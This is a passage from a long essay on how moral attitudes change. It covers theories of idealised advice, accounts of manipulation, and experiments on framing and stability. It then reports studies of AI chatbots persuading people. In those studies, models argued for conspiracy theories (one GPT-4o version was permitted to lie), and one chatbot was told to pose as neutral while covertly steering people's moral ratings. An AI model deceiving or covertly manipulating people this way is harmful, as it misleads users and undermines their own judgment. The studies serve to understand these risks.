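The first starts from the idea that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to grasp how this feels to them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not be moved by what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Similarly, a version of a vengeful man who felt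 every prisoner's misery might well want mercy, but the vengeful man could ask why he should do what somebody so unlike him wants.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Unlike a choice between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means developing or suppressing certain sensibilities. Fully appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

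Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that she could not exist. He adds that the arguments threaten only theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead require a person to know all that she is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory, since she herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning roughly that someone is not upset and has taken in whatever information she can get. Fumagalli similarly drops the requirements of complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, even if some gaps and inconsistencies remain.

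This makes the adviser easier to recognise as oneself, but it also means she can correct less. If a man cannot imagine what prolonged pain is like, a standard limited to what he can know leaves that experience out. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the more demanding standard. He argues that becoming fully informed changes a person for the better, so the changes do not undermine her authority. But his reply needs some measure of benefit, and if that measure is what the fully informed person would approve of, the reply assumes the authority that Rosati questions.

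### Different procedures, different answers

Suppose someone solved both problems, so that the facts reached the vengeful woman in a neutral form and she stayed recognisably herself. Somebody would still have to decide what else her reflection should include. She might study alone or argue with friends. She might keep her anger while she thinks or get rid of it first, and that choice could determine the outcome even if her reasoning contained no false claim or invalid step either way.

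Someone examining her moral attitudes could choose the procedure for reflection herself, but her choice would depend on the attitudes she has now, including the ones she is examining. Leaving the choice to her idealised self doesn't help, because she needs a procedure to find out what that self would choose. A philosopher could choose for her, but he would have to defend his choice, and a defence such as "anger distorts judgment" is hard to separate from a view about which judgments made in anger are wrong. Fumagalli quotes the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden as saying that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are "inescapably normative" concepts.

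We can test a thermometer against an independent standard, but idealising theories typically offer no such check on their procedure. *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the website LessWrong, explains that defenders of these theories usually think the ideal response constitutes the normative fact rather than tracking an independent one.

Some procedures are still better than others. A procedure that includes invented evidence or a blow to the head is worse than one that doesn't, by nearly anybody's standards. Reasonable procedures may also agree about many attitudes. Fumagalli accepts that information and consistency come in degrees, and that how much of them a person needs may vary with the choice she faces. This works for everyday decisions, but for contested moral attitudes it means that "she would give this up on reflection" is incomplete until we specify the kind of reflection.

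### When does influence become manipulation?

Another way to draw the line is to start with *manipulation*, which almost everyone distrusts. It works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgment, and philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of their accounts into three families.

Three accounts of manipulation all face objections. The first says that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink would be a clear case, though such messages don't work as well as people imagine. But a guilt trip is a standard example of manipulation, and its target usually thinks about what to do. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation only has to be hidden, but nagging and peer pressure are manipulative too, and their targets can hardly miss them. Others count any non-rational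 influence as manipulation, which covers too much. Graphic pictures of smoking's harm are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new, and neither is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what he plans to do.

The trickery account treats manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a belief is faulty if it is false, attention is faulty if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. This fits Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone until they give in. The teenager has hidden nothing from them and need not have given them any false beliefs.

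Nagging fits the pressure account, on which manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion. If a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and he takes it to keep on good terms with her, she has neither convinced nor forced him. Pure misdirection is a counterexample to this account, since it involves no pressure. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

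Michael Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. In his view, a manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. This covers both the liar and the nag, since neither cares whether the other person sees a good reason. But a press officer might read out accurate crime figures to win support for a new policy, and be just as willing to read out invented ones. If a listener checks the figures, finds that they bear on her view, and changes her mind, it would be odd to say that he has manipulated her. Klenk could insist that the officer acted manipulatively, but that would not make her new view any worse.

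The example also shows why we cannot use a theory of manipulation to decide which changes of mind have authority. Whether someone manipulated her depends partly on the speaker, but whether her change of mind is sound depends on what she learned and how she reasoned from it. An honest speaker who is mistaken, for instance, can mislead her without manipulating her.

Massimo Renzo's account comes closer to what is needed, because he defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons. According to the encyclopedia, this definition must also specify which reasons count, such as moral reasons or reasons of self-interest. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees. For many practical purposes, it seems best to follow Anne Barnhill's advice to identify the feature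 of an influence that looks suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem.

### Five ways to lose the same attitude

Suppose a man says that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and later says that they do not. Consider five things that could have happened in between:

- (a) He learned that harsh sentences deter little crime.
- (b) He noticed a conflict with his own view of responsibility.
- (c) He heard an offender's life story.
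- (d) He answered a reworded question.
- (e) Someone gave him an invented statistic.

Case (a) is learning if the claim about deterrence is true and he had good evidence for it. If his attitude rested on deterrence, his change of mind is also sound. If his attitude was terminal, he has reasoned badly. "Harsh sentences deter little, so nobody deserves to suffer" has the form of an argument and may have a true premise, but the conclusion does not follow.

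In case (b), suppose he believes that people deserve to suffer only for what they could have avoided, and that most offenders could not have avoided what they did. Comparing these beliefs with his view of punishment is sound reflection. He cannot consistently keep all three, but logic alone doesn't determine which he should give up. He could just as consistently decide that offenders have more control than he had thought. Another person may also have steered him by pointing out this conflict and not mentioning others, so he may not have reflected in a balanced way even if the argument is valid and starts from his own commitments.

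Case (d) is a *framing effect*, a difference in judgment caused by wording or order when the facts described are the same. He has not learned or compared anything, so his second answer has no more authority than his first. This doesn't require manipulation, since the researcher may have changed the wording by accident. It would not be a framing effect if the new wording cleared up a misunderstanding. For example, if he had taken "suffer" to include feeling remorse, and the second question made it clear that it meant physical pain, he would have answered two different questions.

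Case (e) is deception if the speaker knew the statistic was false, and an honest error if she believed it. Either way, the change is unsound because it rests on a falsehood, however carefully he reasoned from it. But suppose the statistic was that harsh sentences double the rate of reoffending, and he stopped supporting them because he had only ever wanted less crime. His response still shows that his attitude was derived, just as well as a response to a true claim could have. If harsh sentences actually reduce reoffending, though, he would support them again as soon as he learned the truth.

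Case (c) is the contested one. Suppose the story is true, and the offender's father beat him, he slept in stairwells at thirteen, and at nineteen he killed a man in a robbery. One can see the listener's change of attitude as learning. He may have known in the abstract that many offenders had terrible childhoods without grasping what that means, and Brandt's procedure requires vividness because people can know facts in this limited way. The listener's pity does not count against the change. Someone who felt nothing while considering what twenty years in a cell are like might well have understood less. Fear of a real danger and anger at a real injustice can likewise be part of seeing a situation accurately.

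One can also see the story as a distortion. It is about one offender, while the listener's attitude was about wrongdoers in general. The storyteller chose it, and an equally true account of the dead man's family might have pushed the listener the other way. If the story made the listener attend only to the offender's childhood, it fits Noggle's description of faulty attention, even though every sentence in it was true.

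More information could settle part of this dispute. The listener could hear from the victim's family, find out how typical the story is, and see whether his new view lasts. But the two sides may still disagree about whether pity suits the situation. A retributivist can say that a murderer's childhood is no reason to spare him, so pity misleads the listener about what the murderer deserves. An opponent can say that pity is a correct response to a man who never had much of a chance. On the trickery account, judging whether the emotion was faulty requires knowing which side is right. That depends on whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which is the question the listener changed his mind about.

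## How easily do moral judgments change without a new reason?

The man who changed his answer when the question was reworded had learned nothing about punishment. Several experiments give an idea of how easily moral judgments change without a new fact or argument.

### Arguing against one's own answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to reverse people's moral opinions on paper. They approached people walking through a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each participant rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). For 81 of them the statements were general moral principles, and for the other 79 they were issues then in the Swedish news. The trick worked as follows:

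1. The researchers printed reversed versions of some statements on the first page and covered them with a lightly glued slip of paper, which carried the original versions.
2. The participant read the statements on the slip and marked her ratings beside them.
3. She folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second. There the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue.
4. When she turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind. Her marks were where she had left them, but the statements beside them now meant the opposite.

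The experimenter asked the participant to read three of her answers aloud and explain them, but two of the three had been reversed. If she had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism, her answer now showed her agreeing that it should be permitted. To rule out a misunderstanding, the experimenter summed up her apparent view in a question ("So you do agree that...?").

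Participants corrected only about half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. The researchers counted a reversal as corrected even if the participant said only afterwards that the statement had felt wrong. Almost nobody suspected a trick. Those who noticed a mismatch assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Many participants also defended the view they had not chosen. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own position at least once. The undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People corrected reversals of strong opinions more often than reversals of mild ones, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

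Hall and colleagues are reluctant to use their trick as a test of whether an attitude is real. Such a test would suggest that these people had no real attitudes to begin with, which would imply that half of the Swedish population had no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day.

Inattention could explain some of the results. The researchers made it easier for participants to correct an answer by setting no time limit and promising not to judge anyone's opinions. But a participant who sees her own pen mark has good evidence of what she answered, and she may trust it more than her memory of one rating among twelve. This would explain why she accepts the answer, but not why she finds it so easy to defend.

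The content of the statements helps explain that. According to one version of a principle, protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important for a society than promoting their welfare. Many people presumably value both. If the reversed statement made such a person appear to put welfare first, she could sincerely defend it with a value she already had. Like the respondents in Slovic's highway experiment, she may never have decided how much weight to give each value.

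### Can a false answer become a real one?

Hall and colleagues told their participants about the trick straight away, so they could not find out whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. At Lund University, 140 people used a tablet to rate 12 political statements about health care, education and the environment. The software then showed each participant four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant, while the other half also had to give their reasons.

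Participants accepted 52% of the reversed answers. When they rated the same statements on paper about a week later, their ratings were on the opposite side from their original answers for 41% of the accepted reversals and 12% of the answers the software had left alone.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the accepted group includes only the reversals that participants didn't correct. They had been less confident about those answers from the start (56 on a scale of 100, compared with 70 for the ones they corrected). A fairer comparison includes all the reversed answers, corrected or not. About 26% of these were on the other side a week later, so the trick kept roughly one answer in seven across the midpoint for a week. This is much smaller than 41%, but it is remarkable for a manipulation that gave people no information about schools or the environment.

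Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. On a 100-point scale, participants who had only read out their answers had moved about 17 points further, soon after the trick, on reversals they accepted than on those they corrected. Among participants who had also explained their answers, the difference was about 26 points. But across all reversed answers, the two groups did not differ reliably. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment with 232 participants reproduced their findings.

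The participants who explained their answers received no arguments but produced their own, so they are not a pure case of change without reasons. A woman who has just argued for putting the state in charge of schools may have thought of a good point that was new to her. If so, her new opinion is partly the result of reflection, even though she only began to reflect because the tablet misled her about her earlier answer. She may also simply have come to think of herself as someone who holds that view. The ratings do not distinguish these possibilities, and neither requires that she gave up a belief on which her old attitude rested.

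### Order and wording

People who have thought hard about a moral problem might be less easily swayed. Philosophers have used this idea to defend relying on judgments about imaginary cases, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this idea on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

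Some of the questions concerned a disease expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people would die under the first programme. In the first scenario of this kind that they saw (this one or a similar one about a nuclear accident), 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about dying, and 32% when it was about being saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

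Each philosopher was randomly assigned one of the two wordings, so the two groups should have been much alike. The gap between their answers therefore implies that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices might be reasonable. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, in which case the two versions describe different prospects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts on framing effects presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, but the wording affected their choices just as much. Mandel's suggestion also would not explain why the wording had less effect in the second scenario, where people's choices moved towards those that others had made under the opposite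 wording.

The order of the questions also affected people's judgments. All participants judged a case in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it will kill one. They also judged a case in which someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The midpoint was 4, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad.

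Order had a much smaller effect on judgments about pushing the man, which averaged 5.5 when pushing came first and 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 45% of participants who considered pushing first rated pushing and diverting as equally bad or good, compared with 24% of those who considered diverting first.

The order and wording effects were no smaller when participants were asked to reflect. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the first boxcar case (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49), though that is still far from ideal reflection. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, but these groups were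 small enough that the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

The order effect can involve some sound reasoning. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly for consistency. Comparing one's judgments this way is part of careful reflection, but someone who starts with the other case can reason just as carefully and reach a different conclusion.

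People's endorsement of general principles may be less sensitive to the order of cases than their verdicts on the cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) found that the order influenced whether philosophers afterwards endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Endorsement was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. In the 2015 study it was 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

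We cannot tell from these experiments how often wording or order changes moral judgments in general, because the researchers picked problems on which earlier studies had found strong effects. Even among these problems, the effects ranged from a 47-point gap to a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

### Asking the same question twice

People sometimes change a moral judgment even though the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented 288 people, nearly all from the UK, with six dilemmas and asked whether someone should cause one person's death to save others. They asked again six to eight days later, after changing the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it").

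Participants changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint. Ratings that crossed it moved by 3.6 points on average, so they were not all small shifts by people who were nearly neutral. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But 46% of participants did not switch sides on any dilemma.

People switched least often (8%) on whether a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to transplant his organs into five others. They switched most often (20%) on whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

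The researchers questioned 241 of the participants a third time after another week, to test whether some had thought about the dilemmas during the first week and changed their minds for good reasons. Such changes would probably last, but the odds of switching sides were about five times as high for participants who had already switched once as for those who had not. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and this group accounted for about a fifth of all the switches. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so reasons may have played a larger part, but there is little sign of it.

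Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that some of the instability may be measurement error. Some online participants may have clicked carelessly or read the story less closely the second time. Tiredness or mood could also have affected the answers, and some people may have made up a new answer about the gas each week.

The two philosophers also argue that such instability is evidence against the idea that stable values generally structure people's moral judgments. But a person could care equally and constantly about all six workers and still be torn about whether to redirect the gas. The philosophers themselves point out that the overall pattern of a person's answers across the dilemmas was fairly stable.

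The rate at which people switch sides on their own matters for any experiment on persuasion. Suppose an advocate talks to 100 people about one of these dilemmas, and a week later 24 of them have switched sides. If 14 would have switched anyway, her net effect is ten people, and we can't tell from their answers which ten. Someone who concludes from one of the 24 switches that the advocate exposed a derived attitude may well be describing a person she did not influence.

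### Does resistance show that an attitude is fundamental?

A person with unshakeable faith may never give up an attitude derived from it, so resistance to change does not prove that an attitude is terminal, though it could still be evidence. People tend to hold an attitude somewhat more steadily over weeks or months if they regard it as a moral matter, and arguments often move them less. But the difference in stability is small and varies a good deal between topics. The extra resistance to persuasion also seems to depend on the argument, since it can disappear when the argument appeals to moral concerns instead of practical ones.

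An experimenter can make people more resistant to persuasion simply by leading them to believe that their attitude has a moral basis. Suppose two men oppose a tax on sugar only because they think it would hurt the poor. An experimenter tells one of them that his view reflects his moral values, and that man then changes his view less than the other when someone argues for the tax. His attitude is still derived from his belief that the tax would hurt the poor, just as the other man's is.

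An attitude's place among a person's other attitudes may also indicate that it is fundamental. Psychologists can represent someone's political views as a network in which connected attitudes tend to go together, and call an attitude central if it has many or strong connections. Theories of belief systems predict that central attitudes are harder to change because the attitudes around them hold them in place.

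Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tested whether central attitudes are harder to shift than peripheral ones. They ran three experiments, one with 890 American conservatives and two with 1,305 and 1,293 American liberals. They used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the audience already holds. Nine of their twelve attempts at persuasion worked, and they found no evidence that central attitudes were harder to shift.

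The preprint *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change* reports panel surveys of 2,731 Americans and experiments with 2,195. Central attitudes were more stable over time than peripheral ones. People also responded to messages attacking their central attitudes with more negative thoughts and feelings, and thought less of the arguments. Yet the messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones. An attitude can therefore be stable over time, and people can react negatively to attacks on it, without it being any harder to change.

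Even if central attitudes had been harder to change, that would not have shown that they were terminal. A connection in such a network shows that two attitudes tend to occur together, not that one supports the other. Coppock and Green (2020) found in survey experiments that changing one political attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions fit together closely. A voter may support a party only for what she expects it to do, even if her loyalty to it is connected to almost all her other political views. She may also want old forests to exist for their own sake, even if her fondness for them is connected to none of those views.

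People may keep a derived attitude because they have defended it in public for years, or because all their friends share it. Their opponents may also be arguing against the wrong belief. In the experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, arguments against the belief a person had called central to her attitude changed the attitude more, and for longer, than arguments against another relevant belief. Someone who opposes nuclear power only because he thinks the reactors are unsafe could hear any number of arguments about cost and still oppose it.

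## What have conversations with AI changed, and for how long?

The opponent of nuclear power kept his view because nobody addressed the belief behind it. A chatbot can ask for his reasons and then respond to them. Researchers have given this task to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and measured how much people's factual beliefs and moral judgments changed. Some researchers contacted the same people again weeks later.

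### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the later work builds on experiments reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A language model summarized the theory in a statement, and each participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, belief fell by 20% on average among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

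A conspiracy theory is a factual belief, but a moral attitude can depend on one. A man who wants certain officials to suffer because he thinks they staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 will stop wanting this if a chatbot convinces him that they didn't. Like the juror who learns that the defendant is innocent, he may still feel the same about people who are guilty.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether the chatbot's patience or apparent neutrality, rather than its evidence, might have changed people's minds. The experiment altered one feature of the conversation at a time, with 1,290 Americans taking part. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was 9.1 to 13.8 points when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, made the model write about half as much,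 or told it to inform rather than persuade. None of these results differed reliably from the standard one, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about half the original effect.

Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The model still said the theory was false, but it used stories and appeals to emotion instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the attacks. The instruction removed specific facts, sources and precise answers together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

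A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, compared the standard conversation with a chat about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after the unrelated chat. A single message written for the individual participant lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not need a conversation. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. These results suggest that people responded mainly to the content. But most moved only part of the way, and only 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

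### Talking people into conspiracy theories

If people respond to what looks like evidence, a model might convince them of falsehoods just as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to lie.

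Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one, and the two effects did not differ reliably in size. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, yet participants thought the model arguing for the theory gave them more new information (6.15 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.14) and made stronger arguments. Large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

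About a quarter of the model's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were plainly false. In another experiment, the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which cut that share to 6%. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. The rise in belief was smaller than before partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 5.1 to 11.5 points across the three experiments with GPT-4o.

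A model can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make. Suppose thirty sound studies have examined whether harsh sentences deter crime, and ten found that they do while twenty found no effect. A chatbot could describe only the ten in detail without saying anything false. A listener who took them for a fair sample would become confident that harsh sentences deter crime, even though the research as a whole counts against it.

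How readily a model argues for a conspiracy theory depends on how its developer built it. In a fourth experiment, researchers told models to argue for one. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, examined opinions on 707 political issues among 76,977 adults in the UK. They gave their models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Compared with a control group, opinions moved 8.3 percentage points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appealing to the audience's moral values was less effective than the instruction just to be persuasive.

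Conversations tended to be about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional checkable claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also links AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to its greater number of checkable claims. But instructing the models to use facts made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Listeners given the fact-based conversations heard more true claims, but also about nine false ones instead of about two.

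Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all their conditions, persuasiveness did not increase with the number of inaccurate claims once they controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, which they can't easily check during a conversation.

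This makes it harder to draw conclusions from a changed attitude. If a conversation only corrected a factual mistake, the change would reveal a good deal about what the attitude rested on. A conversation full of statistics looks like that kind of correction, but if it contains 25 claims, some false and all chosen to support one side, we need to know which claim changed the person's mind and how it bore on her attitude. If that claim was false, she might return to her old attitude on learning the truth.

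### Two chatbots with opposite moral principles

Moral dilemmas make the problem harder because they often have no agreed answer to check a conversation against. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. The deontological chatbot reasoned from duties, such as never killing an innocent person, and the utilitarian one reasoned from consequences, meaning whatever produces the greatest overall well-being.

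The 124 participants in the first study judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

Someone who accepts harming one person to save several may care a great deal about the lives saved, or may not mind harming people much. Counting how often she accepts such harm would not show which. Lyu and colleagues therefore used *process dissociation*, a method that the psychologists Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It compares ten dilemmas in which harm leads to the best outcome with ten in which it does not. For example, one might compare killing a man to save five workers with killing him to save five parcels. The researchers call the first kind incongruent, because duty counts against the harm while the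 consequences favor it, and the second congruent, because both count against it.

The method assumes that concern for consequences decides a share U of a person's answers. It leads her to reject the harm in congruent dilemmas and accept it in incongruent ones. When it does not decide the answer, an aversion to causing harm leads her to reject the harm with probability D, whatever the outcome. This gives two equations:

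share of harm rejected in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harm rejected in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U then gives D.

Suppose a man rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 congruent dilemmas and 6 of the 10 incongruent ones. His U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and his D is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. The table shows three ways his answers might then change, again with invented numbers.

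| | Harm rejected, congruent | Harm rejected, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| He cares more about consequences | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| He becomes less averse to causing harm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| He becomes more averse to causing harm | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the second and third rows, he gives the same number of each answer to the incongruent dilemmas, but his answers to the congruent ones show that he has changed in different ways. The method fails for someone who rejects every harm in the congruent dilemmas and none in the incongruent ones, because her U is 1 and calculating D would mean dividing zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such participant from their first study and four from their second.

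Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. The published scores appear to be standardised, so that 0 is roughly the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Among people who talked to the duty chatbot, the average D score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, and was 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the consequences chatbot, the average U score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, and was 0.44 two weeks later. The other score did not change reliably in either group.

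Two weeks after the conversations, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in D and 0.73 in U, which are medium to fairly large differences by the usual standards of psychology. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change within each group might have come from seeing the dilemmas again, but seeing them again cannot explain why two randomly assigned groups moved apart. Of the 160 recruits, 34 did not complete all three rounds, which could have made the groups less comparable.

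Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalised the arguments instead of just going along with them. The result partly supports this, since nobody was arguing with the participants at the end. But they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they gave after talking to the chatbot. New dilemmas would have better tested whether they had adopted a principle.

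The scores also do not show whether anyone's attitude was terminal. Someone may have a high D because he thinks killing is wrong in itself, because his religion forbids it, or because he doubts that the killing would save anyone. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility as a limitation of such dilemmas. If the duty chatbot persuaded someone that sacrificing one person rarely saves the others, his D could rise even though only a factual belief had changed.

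### From dilemmas to policies

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The 274 American participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with each of eleven proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had not discussed the policies.

Compared with the control group, the duty chatbot again raised D and this time also lowered U, while the consequences chatbot raised U and left D about the same. People with a higher D tended to favour the policies less. The researchers estimated that, by raising D, the duty chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all eleven. The estimated reduction in agreement was 0.52 points for free choice on abortion, 0.44 for compulsory vaccination and 0.31 for using torture and other methods to interrogate terrorists. They found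 no such effect for the consequences chatbot.

These policies do not all belong to one political side. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of duties prefer to avoid taking an active part in something that may be wrong, and so reject new policies in general. Another explanation is that discussing twenty harmful acts with a chatbot that argued from strict rules made people more ready to reject whatever came next.

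The estimates also cover only the chatbot's influence through D. They don't show how much overall support for a policy fell, because the chatbot lowered U as well, which could have raised or lowered support. And because participants rated the policies only once, directly after the dilemmas, the study can't show whether any change in their political views lasted.

### Steering judgments of everyday wrongs

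*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used less extreme cases. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and also rated how much punishment the person responsible for each deserved. The acts included a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler.

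After rating an act, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, a chatbot made small talk, for example about whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, the participants rated all eight acts again.

The researchers instructed the persuasive chatbot to present itself as neutral and never reveal its aim. If the participant's first rating was above 5, it brought up considerations such as the person's motives, the pressure of the situation or the chance to repair the damage. If the rating was below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role or alternatives he had neglected. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It also asked participants for their reasons and summed up points of agreement, so the conversation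 could easily feel like balanced reflection.

Some of these considerations may also have changed what people imagined. The description of the manager includes no pressure from his family. If the chatbot led someone to picture such pressure, she may have rated a different act more mildly without becoming more tolerant of favouritism.

Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Where it had urged strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. The second result comes from only 26 people, because the other 21 had no such act among their four. Ratings of acts the chatbot did not discuss hardly changed on average.

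Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant. Their claim relies on larger standardised effect sizes at follow-up. For the strict group, though, dividing the average change by the typical spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 both straight after the conversation and two weeks later.

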